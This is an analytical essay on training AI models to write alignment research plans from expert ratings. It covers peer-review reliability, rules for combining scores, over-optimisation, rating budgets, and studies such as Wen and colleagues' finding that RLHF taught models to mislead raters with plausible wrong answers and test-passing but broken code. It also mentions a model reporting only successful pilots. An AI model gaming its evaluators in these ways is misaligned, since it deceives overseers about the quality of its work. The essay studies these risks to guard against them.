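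Experts may also object to risk rather than novelty. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined renewal decisions for 103,164 funding cycles of NIH grants. They measured risk in four ways, including whether the research had produced extreme successes or failures and whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work. The riskiest tenth of grants had renewal rates 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points lower than the least risky tenth, depending on the measure. More novel grants, however, had higher renewal rates.

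Some of the penalty for risk may be justified, because funders have good reasons to avoid failures. But when risky grants were renewed, later patents cited their publications more often than publications from safer grants, which suggests that the penalty was too large. Azoulay and Greenblatt had data only on grants that had already won funding once, so they expect the penalty among all applications to be larger.

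This suggests that experts rating AI-written research are more likely to undervalue novel ideas and plans than novel papers. A developer could have the model run a small pilot experiment and attach the results before experts rate the plan. This would take computing time, and the model could learn to report only the pilots that worked.

### What training adds

Researchers can send a rejected paper to another journal, as happened with most of the rejected medical papers. A model in training has no such alternative, because every plan it writes gets its reward from the same source. Small differences in reward also add up over many updates.

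Suppose a model writes two kinds of plan equally often. Experts always give the safe kind four 6s and the contested kind 9, 9, 3 and 2, so the contested kind's mean score is only a quarter of a point lower. In a simple version of training, each update multiplies the probability of each kind by e^(0.1 × reward) and then rescales the two to add up to 1. If the reward is the mean score, contested plans fall from 50% of the output to 8% after 100 updates and to below 1% after 200.

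Using the mean of the top two scores doesn't solve this, because it creates a 3-point gap in the other direction, and safe plans fall below 1% after 16 updates. Training pushes the model towards whatever the rule favours, so a slightly wrong rule can still remove most of one kind of work.

Developers can slow this down with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the example, the odds of a contested plan would then settle at

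odds = e^(−0.25/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, contested plans would still make up 44% of the output, but with β = 0.05 they would make up less than 1%. A strong penalty preserves variety, but it also preserves the model's bad habits.

Scientists seem to adapt in a similar way. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey in which 78% of researchers supported by the Fast Grants funding programme said they would change their research substantially if funders' demands didn't constrain them. Some would test hypotheses that others consider unlikely to succeed. It isn't clear how much training on expert ratings would narrow an AI's research in practice. The example assumes that the model's plans fall into two fixed kinds, but a real model might learn to write plans that win over the sceptics.

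### Is contested work contested because it is weak?

A low score often means that a rater has noticed a real problem, so a rule that favours contested plans may mostly favour flawed ones. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, examined 227 biomedical grants funded between 1999 and 2006. Grants with better mean scores received more citations, and the best-scoring ones received about twice the average. Reviewer disagreement was unrelated to citations. If contested projects were high-risk bets, their citations should also have varied more, but they varied slightly less.

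This supports the objection, but the sample contained mostly one kind of disagreement. Applications needed a good mean score to win funding, and only 11% did. The spread of scores had a correlation of 0.80 with an application's worst score and only 0.05 with its best, so when reviewers disagreed, it was usually because one was much harsher than the rest. Applications that one reviewer loved and the others disliked didn't get funded, so nobody knows how they would have turned out. The study is therefore good evidence that a lone critic isn't a sign of exceptional research, but it doesn't test whether a lone supporter is.

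Disagreement may also be partly luck. In the Norwegian grant data, Hesselberg and colleagues attributed 24.1% of the variation in disagreement to the applications, and their model left 55.2% unexplained. Even the 24.1% may include some luck, because one reviewer with an unusual opinion makes everyone's scores for that application look further apart. A different set of reviewers might often have agreed about an application that split the first set.

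However, the objection doesn't settle which rule is best, because rewarding contested plans could be worthwhile even if most of them are weak, as long as they are excellent more often than the safe plans that would otherwise win. What the raters disagree about probably matters more than how much they disagree. Barnett and colleagues suggest that disagreement about methods may mean a study isn't viable, while disagreement about goals is more subjective and leaves more room for one reviewer to be right about a big return.

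A developer could therefore ask raters to score a plan's soundness and its importance separately, and use the mean for soundness and the top scores for importance. This would take raters more time, and they may not judge the two independently, since people who find a topic dull may also be quicker to find fault with the method. If raters disagree along schools of thought, the developer also has to decide how much weight to give each school.

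### Rules that reward strong support

The table shows how four rules would score the two plans from before and a third plan that only one expert likes.

| Scores | Mean | Mean of top two | Highest score | Mean plus 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6 | 6.00 |
| 9, 9, 3, 2 | 5.75 | 9.00 | 9 | 6.82 |
| 9, 3, 3, 2 | 4.25 | 6.00 | 9 | 5.02 |

Using the highest score is an extreme form of a champion's vote, which lets one expert get a proposal approved. Barnett and colleagues note that some funders give each panel member a wildcard to fund an application whatever the others think. In 2021, NeurIPS in effect gave such a vote to each of the two committees reviewing its 882 duplicated papers. As a result, it accepted about 300 of them instead of about 200.

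Wildcards work because they are scarce, so experts have to save them for plans that deserve them. In training, a reward model that has learned what an expert likes to champion could have the same effect as thousands of wildcards. The AI would then only have to please whichever expert is easiest to please. It would be safer to let only human experts use wildcards, limit how many each expert gets, and let the other raters block one by naming a specific flaw, but few plans would then benefit.

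Averaging the top two scores is an upper-quantile rule, one that uses only the highest scores. A plan needs at least two supporters to score well, so the rule separates the second plan from the third, but it also inflates the scores of confusing plans more than those of clear ones. Suppose four raters score two equally good plans from 0 to 100, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points for a clear plan and 20 for a vague one. On average, the rule would score the clear plan about 3 points above its true quality and the vague plan about 13 points above. A model could learn to write plans that each rater interprets differently. The rule also wastes some of the raters' work, since the mean of the top two of four scores is about as noisy as a plain mean of three.

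A bonus for disagreement uses all the scores and raises a project's rating according to their spread. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants to rank projects for funding, using real project summaries with randomly assigned, made-up review scores. On average, participants would accept a mean score 0.1 points lower if the variance was 1 higher. This is the bonus used in the table. They showed no additional preference for projects that divided reviewers into two camps.

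The participants who worked closest to a project's field liked disagreement the most. When Carson and colleagues gave a separate group of scientists a smaller budget, the scientists tended to cut the contested projects, but they didn't add many when given a bigger one. Applying the participants' preferences to scores from real and simulated reviews would have changed about 5% of funding decisions, or 10% if only the closest experts counted.

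These figures measure what scientists prefer, not whether the contested projects would have produced better research. The bonus's weight also has to stay small. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1, scores of 9, 9, 3 and 2 would give a reward of 11.1, more than a plan that got a 9 from all four experts. The model could then raise its reward by writing plans that half the experts dislike. Even with a weight of 0.1, a lower score occasionally raises the reward, since a plan with scores of 9, 9, 9 and 1 gets slightly more than one with 9, 9, 9 and 2.

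With any of these rules, the developer has to keep every expert's score, and the reward model has to predict the individual scores or their spread. Predicting either probably takes more data than predicting the mean.

Lotteries are the least ambitious remedy. Barnett and colleagues describe a proposal to fund every application that reviewers agree is excellent, then spend the rest of the money at random on applications that divided them but got some high scores. In training, giving the same reward to every plan above a certain standard has the same average effect as a lottery and adds no noise. It also removes the pressure to prefer a safe plan to a contested one, as long as both meet the standard. But the reward no longer encourages improvement once the model's plans meet the standard, so the developer would have to keep raising it.

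Trials by funders could show which rule for combining reviewers' scores leads to better research, but results are scarce. Carson and colleagues think a large experiment on this is probably politically infeasible. They mention that Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan were running a related one with the Novo Nordisk Foundation in 2023.

AI developers could run such a trial more easily than most funders, because many of the experiments in AI-written plans take only about a week. They could pick contested and uncontested plans at random, carry them all out, and compare the results. The trial would cost far more than collecting ratings, and someone would still have to judge how valuable the results were. It also wouldn't work for conceptual arguments.

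## Does a high expert rating mean the research is right?

Better ways of collecting and combining ratings make a reward match expert opinion more closely, but the experts may be wrong. In its 2022 plan, OpenAI assumed that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. That would let experts reward good research they couldn't have done themselves, but if the assumption is false, training may produce mistaken research that experts rate highly.

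### Is evaluating research easier than producing it?

Someone who produces research has to search a huge number of possible ideas for a good one, while an evaluator only has to judge the one they are given. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) connects this to the P versus NP question in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Anyone who can check a solution can also find one by trying candidates until one passes, as with a combination lock, so finding a solution is harder only because of the time the search takes.

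Experts sometimes approve bad plans, so a high rating doesn't guarantee that the research is right. Selecting the plans that experts rate highly still raises average quality, but it also picks out bad plans that the experts mistake for good ones, and a longer search finds more of them.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three AI models wrote solutions to difficult maths problems and then checked their own steps. Each model judged steps correctly more often than it wrote correct steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models are better at checking than at solving, because a checker that approves every step is right as often as the steps are.

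A reviewer's claim that a study has a fault is also easier to check than a claim that it has none. Anyone can check whether an experiment lacks a control group, but confirming that nothing is missing requires thinking through everything the experiment needs, which is most of the work of designing it.

Carlsmith's answer depends on the kind of research. He compares much of empirical alignment research to biology, physics and computer science, where he thinks human evaluation has a decent record, or at least a better one than in philosophy or futurism. Companies that want AI to do research in those fields will have to solve the same evaluation problems, and he expects alignment to benefit. He assumes here that the AI isn't secretly working against its evaluators.

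This comparison supports empirical research more than it supports ratings. The sciences owe their good record to researchers repeating experiments and dropping ideas that fail, over a long time. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. An expert who rates a plan during training has to do so before anyone has run the experiment.

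Early ratings may favour AI-written ideas. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), AI ideas in studies by Si and colleagues lost more of their quality than human ones when researchers carried them out.

### How many planted errors do reviewers find?

Researchers can test reviewers by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers report. Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

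In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the major errors. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper had only a slight effect.

These counts probably understate what reviewers noticed. One of the *BMJ*'s reviewers later wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. He was counted as missing most of the errors, although his verdict was right.

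For a reward, a reviewer's verdict matters more than the number of errors they find, but reviewers who miss a serious error are more likely to reach the wrong verdict. In Schroter and colleagues' study, the error that reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed it, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't reject the paper. A paper with nine major errors also gives a reviewer nine chances to find a reason to reject it. If a plan has only one, a reviewer who notices 30% of major errors will miss it about 70% of the time.

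Newer tests mostly measure AI reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that these systems detected between 1.7% and 81.1% of 180 errors planted in machine learning papers, depending on the system. The best systems found a much larger share than the *BMJ* reviewers did, although the errors and fields were different.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested a task closer to rating experiment plans. They took experiments from prominent machine learning papers and made a second version of each with one serious flaw, typically by changing about 2% of a 1,050-word description. They showed AI models each pair in both orders and asked which version was sounder. Opus 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose the original both times in 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

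When Opus 5 scored each version separately, it scored the original higher than the flawed one only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward based on separate scores would often miss such flaws. Models also tended to prefer flawed versions that seemed more specific or conventional. One model noticed that a design gave a method information it shouldn't have had, but preferred that design because it disclosed this.

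The test may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for several models, and people with graduate training in machine learning confirmed the flaw in only an estimated 86% of the pairs. These people knew one version in each pair was flawed, so their answers don't show how many flaws experts would notice unprompted.

The wording of the request can make a difference. Models did better when Ebadian and colleagues told them that one version contained a flaw. *FLAWS* (2025) cites an earlier study in which language models found more errors when asked to look for them than when asked to review the paper. If human experts respond the same way, a developer should ask them to search for flaws before scoring.

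### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

The errors in these tests were not designed to get past reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI-produced alignment research will be harder to find, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage the work.

Bowkis and colleagues claim that alignment research includes tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Schroter and colleagues' results with planted errors partly support this, since reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors concerning a study's context. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval favours errors that reviewers miss, that AI systems make mistakes unlike human ones, and that their outputs share mistakes. They also expect reviewers to face much more work and, eventually, arguments that no human can follow. They conclude that human approval doesn't show that research is correct, so training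 directly on approval is not enough for these tasks.

#### Training favours errors that reviewers miss

Suppose a model's plans contain 50 obvious errors, which raters catch 80% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 20% of the time. If training removes every error that the raters catch, 10 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones remain. The raters would catch only 16 of these 50. After a second round, 34 errors remain, and the raters would catch 8 of them.

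This part of the argument is hard to dispute, but it doesn't imply that the research gets worse. In the example, the number of errors falls from 100 to 34. However, the developer sees only the caught errors, which fall from 50 to 8, and may conclude that the model has improved more than it has. The outcome is worse if the model learns to turn obvious errors into subtle ones instead of removing them.

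In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can teach a model to win approval for wrong answers. They trained small language models on two tasks with known answers, so they could compare human approval with correctness. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

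Wen and colleagues scored answers to the questions with a reward model trained on human judgements of the same task and, in a separate run, with one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters. Raters in a pilot study ran an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests.

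Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. These raters could earn more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
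|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. With the task-specific reward model, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

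The trained models learned to make more convincing mistakes. They invented evidence that sounded more plausible and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on running tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

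Over-optimisation of a reward model is easier to discover because the experts' own ratings fall. In this experiment the human ratings rose, so asking the raters again would only have confirmed the apparent improvement.

Senior alignment researchers with an hour per plan would probably do better than people with three minutes per answer. The models were also far weaker than current ones, which might make fewer mistakes but could also argue for them more persuasively. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often, which is the clearest sign that the original reward was to blame. For much of alignment research, nobody has a way to reward true correctness.

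#### AI mistakes may not look like human ones

Bowkis and colleagues imagine one unfamiliar mistake, in which an AI researcher writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could recognize the test from the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check.

So far, there is little evidence that AI research is full of mistakes that reviewers can't recognise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions by human researchers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage and a separate compute budget. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6.

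The agents' papers got a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and its reviewer thought the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. The other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Its agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow. Human authors make all these mistakes too.

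There is some evidence that evaluating research is easier than producing it. The agents' own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made. But it listed the most damaging problems among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues think AI can judge research better than it can produce it, but they note that both papers were bad, so the AI reviewer might have rejected a good one too.

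The human reviewers worked under unusually favourable conditions. They had spent months on the same question, and nobody had trained the agents on their ratings. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The reviewers did know that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach, but the scores were so low that this is unlikely to have changed the verdict.

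The two experiments don't conflict, because experts can often recognise bad AI research today but may be less able to once a model has trained on their approval. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study contained fewer of the errors that raters usually look for, so training may cause unfamiliar mistakes as much as any basic difference between AI and human thinking does.

The growing volume of AI research is a more practical problem. During training, a developer can have experts rate a random sample. Sampling doesn't work for a safety assessment that relies on hundreds of studies, because one flawed study could change the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an AI picks the most important studies for humans to read, the humans have to trust its choice.

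Arguments that no human can follow are still hypothetical. Experts could give low scores to anything they don't understand, as Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers did. The model would then learn to write more clearly, but it might also learn to avoid correct arguments that are hard to explain or to make wrong ones easy to follow.

### Shared errors and additional raters

Copies of one AI model share their weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI models behave.

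Suppose a developer thinks scheming is as likely as not, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make the odds 1,024 to 1 against scheming, or about a one in a thousand chance of it. If one result guarantees the other nine, the ten count as one, and the odds are only 2 to 1, or a one in three chance of scheming. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI model also share their training.

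The same problem affects reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Running the same model three times didn't uncover more errors, but pooling the results of all the systems raised the total to 93. This suggests that using different reviewers catches more errors than running one reviewer repeatedly. Litvak didn't measure how many of the systems' other complaints were false alarms.

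All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured, and no system flagged its absence. If the eleven systems in his table had missed errors independently, the expected number missed by all of them would be about 0.015. The actual number was seven because some errors were hard for every system to detect.

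We can work out what such a shared blind spot does to a panel of human experts. Let s be the share of errors that no expert can see, and q the chance that one expert notices any other error. If the experts work independently, n of them together find

(1 − s) × (1 − (1 − q)^n)

of all the errors. The table assumes that one expert finds 30%, as in the *BMJ* studies, and compares a panel with no blind spot with one that can't see 20% of the errors.

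| Experts | Found with no blind spot | Found with a 20% blind spot | Share of missed errors in the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 29% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% | 51% |
| 10 | 97% | 79% | 96% |

Using more experts still helps, cutting the share of errors missed from 70% to 21%, but no number of experts can find more than 80%. Almost all the errors that ten experts miss are in the blind spot, so further training on their ratings does little to correct them. Adding raters also doesn't remove a mistaken preference that they all share.

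A developer therefore needs checks that don't depend on the same judgement. A rubric can include a question about a known type of omission, such as whether the paper reports everything the researchers measured, but it can't cover omissions nobody has thought of. The developer could also carry out a random sample of highly rated experiment plans and see whether the results support what the raters expected.

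Conceptual arguments and safety assessments don't produce such results. For these, Bowkis and colleagues consider training the AI on related tasks that are easier to judge and relying on the skill to carry over. But the developer can't confirm that it has carried over without judging the harder task. Another option is to break a task into parts that people can judge more easily. Some parts would still need expert judgement, and someone would have to combine the answers while allowing for errors the answers share.

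Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing such methods on tasks that a specialist can judge but a non-specialist can't. Researchers could then measure how often a method leads the non-specialist to the specialist's answer. This works only where the specialist's judgement is reliable.

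## How many expert ratings does a training run need?

Good ratings are only useful for training if a developer can get enough of them. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather Than Qualitative Problem*, focuses on the case where an AI takes very many actions and people could judge any one of them, given enough time, but don't have enough time to judge them all. He considers this case more central than actions that no human could understand, which he argues get too much attention from people who study how to supervise AI. In the case he describes, the developer has to decide how much expert time to spend on each action, which determines how subtle a fault the experts can catch.

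In training on expert ratings, the developer has to decide how many experts rate each plan and how many plans they rate in total.

### Raters per plan

Averaging several ratings of a plan makes the result more reliable, because the variance of the raters' errors shrinks in proportion to the number of raters while the differences between plans stay the same. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability R of the average of n ratings, if one rating has reliability r:

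R = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

To find how many raters are needed, we solve it for n:

n = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

If one rating has a reliability of 0.2, which is typical of grant reviewers, reaching 0.8 takes (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 16 raters. If one rating has a reliability of 0.34, the higher of the two averages for journal referees, it takes 8 raters (7.8 rounded up). The table also covers eight similar plans by one model, where the reliability of a single rating could be as low as 0.11.

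| Reliability of one rating | Raters for 0.5 | Raters for 0.8 | Raters for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 8 | 32 | 72 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.34 | 2 | 8 | 18 |

The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent, so it doesn't apply to scores that raters have agreed on in discussion.

### Noise and shared bias

Sixteen raters per plan would be very expensive, but a reward doesn't have to be that reliable. Suppose a plan deserves a score 12 points above the average of its group of eight, and different experts' scores for the same plan have a standard deviation of 14 points. With one rating per plan, the measured advantage averages +12, with a standard deviation of about 13. It is negative about 18% of the time, and the update then makes the model less likely to write plans like this one. Over many plans, the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

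Ye and Benton's approximation for the effect of an update shows why. Let R be a plan's true quality, A its true advantage, and e the error in the measured advantage. The expected improvement is proportional to

E[R × (A + e)] = E[R × A] + E[R × e]

If the error averages zero for every plan, the last term is zero, and the expected update is the same as with perfect ratings. But individual updates vary more, so training needs more of them.

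Suppose that every expert adds 10 points to any plan that uses a fashionable method, and that half the plans in a group use it. After the algorithm subtracts the group's average, those plans get 5 points too many and the others 5 too few. A plan that uses the method and should be 3 points below the average gets +2, while a plan that doesn't use it and should be 3 points above gets −2. Asking sixteen experts instead of one doesn't change this, and each update makes the fashionable method more common. If the method also makes plans worse, E[R × e] is negative, and long training could lower their quality.

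The result for noise is exact only if the update is proportional to the scores. Many algorithms also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of scores within the group, which noise increases. If the plans' quality has a standard deviation of 5 points and noise raises the standard deviation of their scores to 15, the average step towards better plans is about a third as large, so training is slower but still goes in the right direction.

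As with conference papers, part of a high score is luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if quality and errors both follow bell curves, a plan's expected lead in quality is its lead in score multiplied by the ICC. With errors of this kind, a higher score still means a better plan on average. In the paper's experiments, quality fell while the score rose, so the reward models must have made other kinds of errors too.

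### More raters or more plans?

Suppose the developer can afford B ratings and gives each plan n of them, so that the experts rate B/n plans. The variance of the resulting update is then roughly proportional to

(n × V_w + V_r) / B

where V_w is the variance in quality and V_r the variance of the errors. The result is smallest when n is 1. With a reliability of 0.2, V_r is four times V_w, so the top of the fraction is 5 × V_w with one rater per plan, 8 × V_w with four, and 20 × V_w with sixteen. A developer who spends 1,600 ratings on 100 plans gets very reliable scores, but an update four times as variable as one based on single ratings of 1,600 plans. The model can write new plans cheaply, and a second opinion on an old plan takes as much expert time as a first opinion on a new one.

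A few cases call for more than one rater. A safety assessment is a single document, so errors in its rating can't average out over thousands of others. Any rule that rewards strong support or disagreement needs more than one score per plan. A developer also can't tell how reliable the ratings are unless two experts rate some of the same plans, so it would make sense to have a second expert rate perhaps a tenth of them.

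The developer should have one expert score all the plans for a proposal, so that the expert's harshness cancels out when the plans are compared. Different proposals should go to different experts, because otherwise one person's tastes would bias the ratings for all of them.

### How far ratings can take a model

Most of the evidence on how many ratings a whole run needs comes from experiments on reward models, where over-optimisation sets the limit. Gao and colleagues found human ratings too expensive for measuring over-optimisation, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices between pairs of answers. Because they could score answers with the large model at any time, they could see when optimising against a smaller model stopped improving those scores.

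In every case the large model's score rose at first and later fell. When the reward model simply picked the best of n answers, the gain followed

gain = d(α − β·d)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from those of the original model, α the initial rate of improvement, and β how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. (Precisely, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the last d.

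In Gao and colleagues' experiments, more ratings gave a higher peak and less over-optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, and larger models needed almost as many. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. The threshold may not apply today, since the experiments used small models from the GPT-3 era and Gao and colleagues noted that it contradicted some of their other findings. A current model can also judge a plan fairly well before it has seen any expert ratings.

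Training directly on the experts' comparisons, without a reward model, doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Using GPT-4 as the judge, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that such methods over-optimise along much the same curve as methods with a reward model. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. They prove that

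gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the permitted divergence from the original model, and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The model can't do better than pick the best of the relevant ones, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as their number grows. Letting K grow faster than the logarithm of M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

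Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of humans, fitted this well. On the fitted curve, the first 10,000 or so comparisons bring half of the improvement over that range. A curve based on log M fits almost as well and puts the halfway point at about 13,000. The trend also held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change 33.6% of the labels, which supports using single, noisy ratings.

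These returns apply to ratings collected all at once on the original model's outputs. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that the original model had written, rather than training a model by reinforcement learning. Ratings of the original outputs become less useful once training has changed what the model writes, so it may be better to collect ratings during training.

### Collecting ratings during training

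Ye and Benton trained Haiku to write experiment plans, with Opus as the expert. They had about 300 research proposals for training and 60 others for testing. They trained Haiku until the expert's scores for new plans began to fall, updated the reward model with the expert's feedback on a fresh batch, and repeated the process. They used another copy of Haiku as the reward model because the developers of future systems may also have to rely on reward models weaker than their experts.

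They compared each method with training directly on about 100,000 of Opus's own scores, which had produced the 18-point gain. The table shows how much of that gain each method recovered. It also shows the results of the parallel experiment on short stories, in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was the writer.

| Method | Gain recovered, research plans | Gain recovered, short stories |
|---|---|---|
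| Reward model without expert updates | 39% | 8% |
| Expert feedback in the reward model's prompt | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer ratings | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer |
| Reward model fine-tuned on expert feedback | 100%, with 10 times fewer ratings | 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer |

The first row still depends on the expert. Opus checked the plans every 50 to 100 training steps, and Ye and Benton used the last version of Haiku before its score fell. A developer without these checks wouldn't know when to stop and might train until the gain disappeared.

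For the second row, Opus graded ten plans and wrote a rubric based on them, which the reward model used to score new plans. Ye and Benton generated ten such rubrics at a time and kept the three that agreed best with Opus on up to 960 rated plans. After every 50 training steps, Opus rated 100 plans to check for over-optimisation. Most of the ratings were used to choose rubrics and run these checks. Updating the rubrics after the first round helped little, and for research plans the result was no better than the 39% without updates. Giving the reward model examples of graded plans instead of a rubric was largely ineffective.

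Fine-tuning worked much better. In the version with fewer ratings, Opus rated 3,000 plans before training and another 1,500 after every 250 steps. Haiku wrote 128 plans per step, so the reward model scored 32,000 plans for every 1,500 new Opus ratings. These runs updated the reward model at fixed intervals instead of waiting for over-optimisation, because fine-tuned reward models were less prone to it. The version with twice as many ratings recovered the same gain, so fewer than 10,000 ratings might also be enough, but Ye and Benton didn't test a smaller number on research plans.

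There is probably a minimum number of ratings, though. In the story experiment, fine-tuning on a small number of ratings made the reward model agree less with the expert, and it took a larger batch to increase their agreement. Ye and Benton suggest starting with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings.

The story experiment also supports collecting ratings during training. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the original model, reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the one from the first round did not. That reward model was trained only on the original model's stories, so it judged later stories less accurately. Having the expert rate stories on which the reward model was unsure or disagreed with the expert was no more useful than choosing stories at random.

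No human rated anything in these experiments, so 10,000 doesn't estimate how many ratings human experts would have to provide. Opus is probably a more consistent judge than a group of researchers. Its repeated scores for the same story had a variance of about 20, while a standard deviation of 14 points among experts' scores would mean a variance of about 200. If the plans differ in quality with a variance of 25, matching the precision of Opus's ratings would take (25 + 200) / (25 + 20) = 5 times as many human ratings, or about 50,000. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured either variance for these plans.

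Haiku may also find it easier to imitate another Anthropic model than people. But human experts might notice things in a plan that Opus doesn't, which would make each report more valuable. Nobody carried out the plans, so the 18-point gain shows that Haiku learned to write plans that Opus prefers, not necessarily better ones. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and the results varied noticeably between runs.

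### What written feedback adds

An expert who has read a plan closely enough to score it can also explain the score, and Ye and Benton's story experiment suggests that the explanation is useful. They trained one reward model on Opus's scores alone, with as many ratings as the fine-tuned version that used the most. Training over-optimised against this model within 200 steps of every update. The version trained on full reports needed an update only every 800 steps and recovered the whole gain.

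However, the reward model trained on scores produced a number directly, while the other wrote a criticism first. Some of the difference may therefore come from reasoning before scoring and not from the information in Opus's reports. Ye and Benton also didn't repeat the comparison on research plans.

Another test used Opus's criticism of stories without its scores. The reward model read the criticism of a story and wrote its own assessment and score. After any assessments that mentioned the criticism were removed, the model was trained to produce the remaining ones without seeing it. This recovered about 80% of the gain, as much as training on criticism and scores together did with the same number of ratings. If the result holds for human experts, they could describe what is wrong with a plan and leave the scoring to the reward model, which would also avoid the problem of some raters being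 harsher than others.

### Fewer and slower ratings

Future training runs might need fewer ratings than these experiments suggest. Shlegeris notes that larger models may learn more from each example in reinforcement learning. The best strategy could then be to collect "many fewer and much more expensive labels" than developers do today. An expert might spend a day on one plan, running part of the experiment and writing a long report. Ye and Benton's results fit this, since detailed feedback was more useful than scores, but they didn't vary how much effort the expert put into each report.

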